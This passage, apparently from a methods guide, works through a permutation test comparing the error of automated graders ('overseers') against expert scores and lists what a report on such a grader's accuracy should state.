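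The running example is small enough to check every combination of swaps. C's MAE is 1.25 points lower than A's, and only 2 of the 256 combinations produce a difference that large in either direction (p = 0.008). C's MAE is 1.00 point lower than B's, and 32 combinations produce a difference that large (p = 0.125). The first difference is much clearer because C is closer to the expert than A on every output, whereas B ties with C on two outputs and is closer on one.

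### What a report should state

Rao and Callison-Burch end with a checklist of eleven points, mostly for yes-or-no verdicts. For graded outputs, a report on an overseer should state at least:

- what the scores are for, and which statistic the researchers chose for that use before seeing the results
- the grading scale, the numbers of tasks, systems and outputs, and how often the experts gave each grade
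- the exact version of the statistic, such as tau-b or ICC(A,1), and whether it covers pooled outputs, outputs within tasks or system averages
- the number of ties, refusals and missing scores, and how the calculation treats them
- the offset and the MAE for each important kind of output, next to the MAE of a constant guess
- how many experts graded each output, and how well they agreed before any discussion
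- a confidence interval and the unit of resampling, with a paired test for any claim that one overseer is better than another
- which expert grades the researchers used for recalibration or for choosing a threshold, and which they kept for the test
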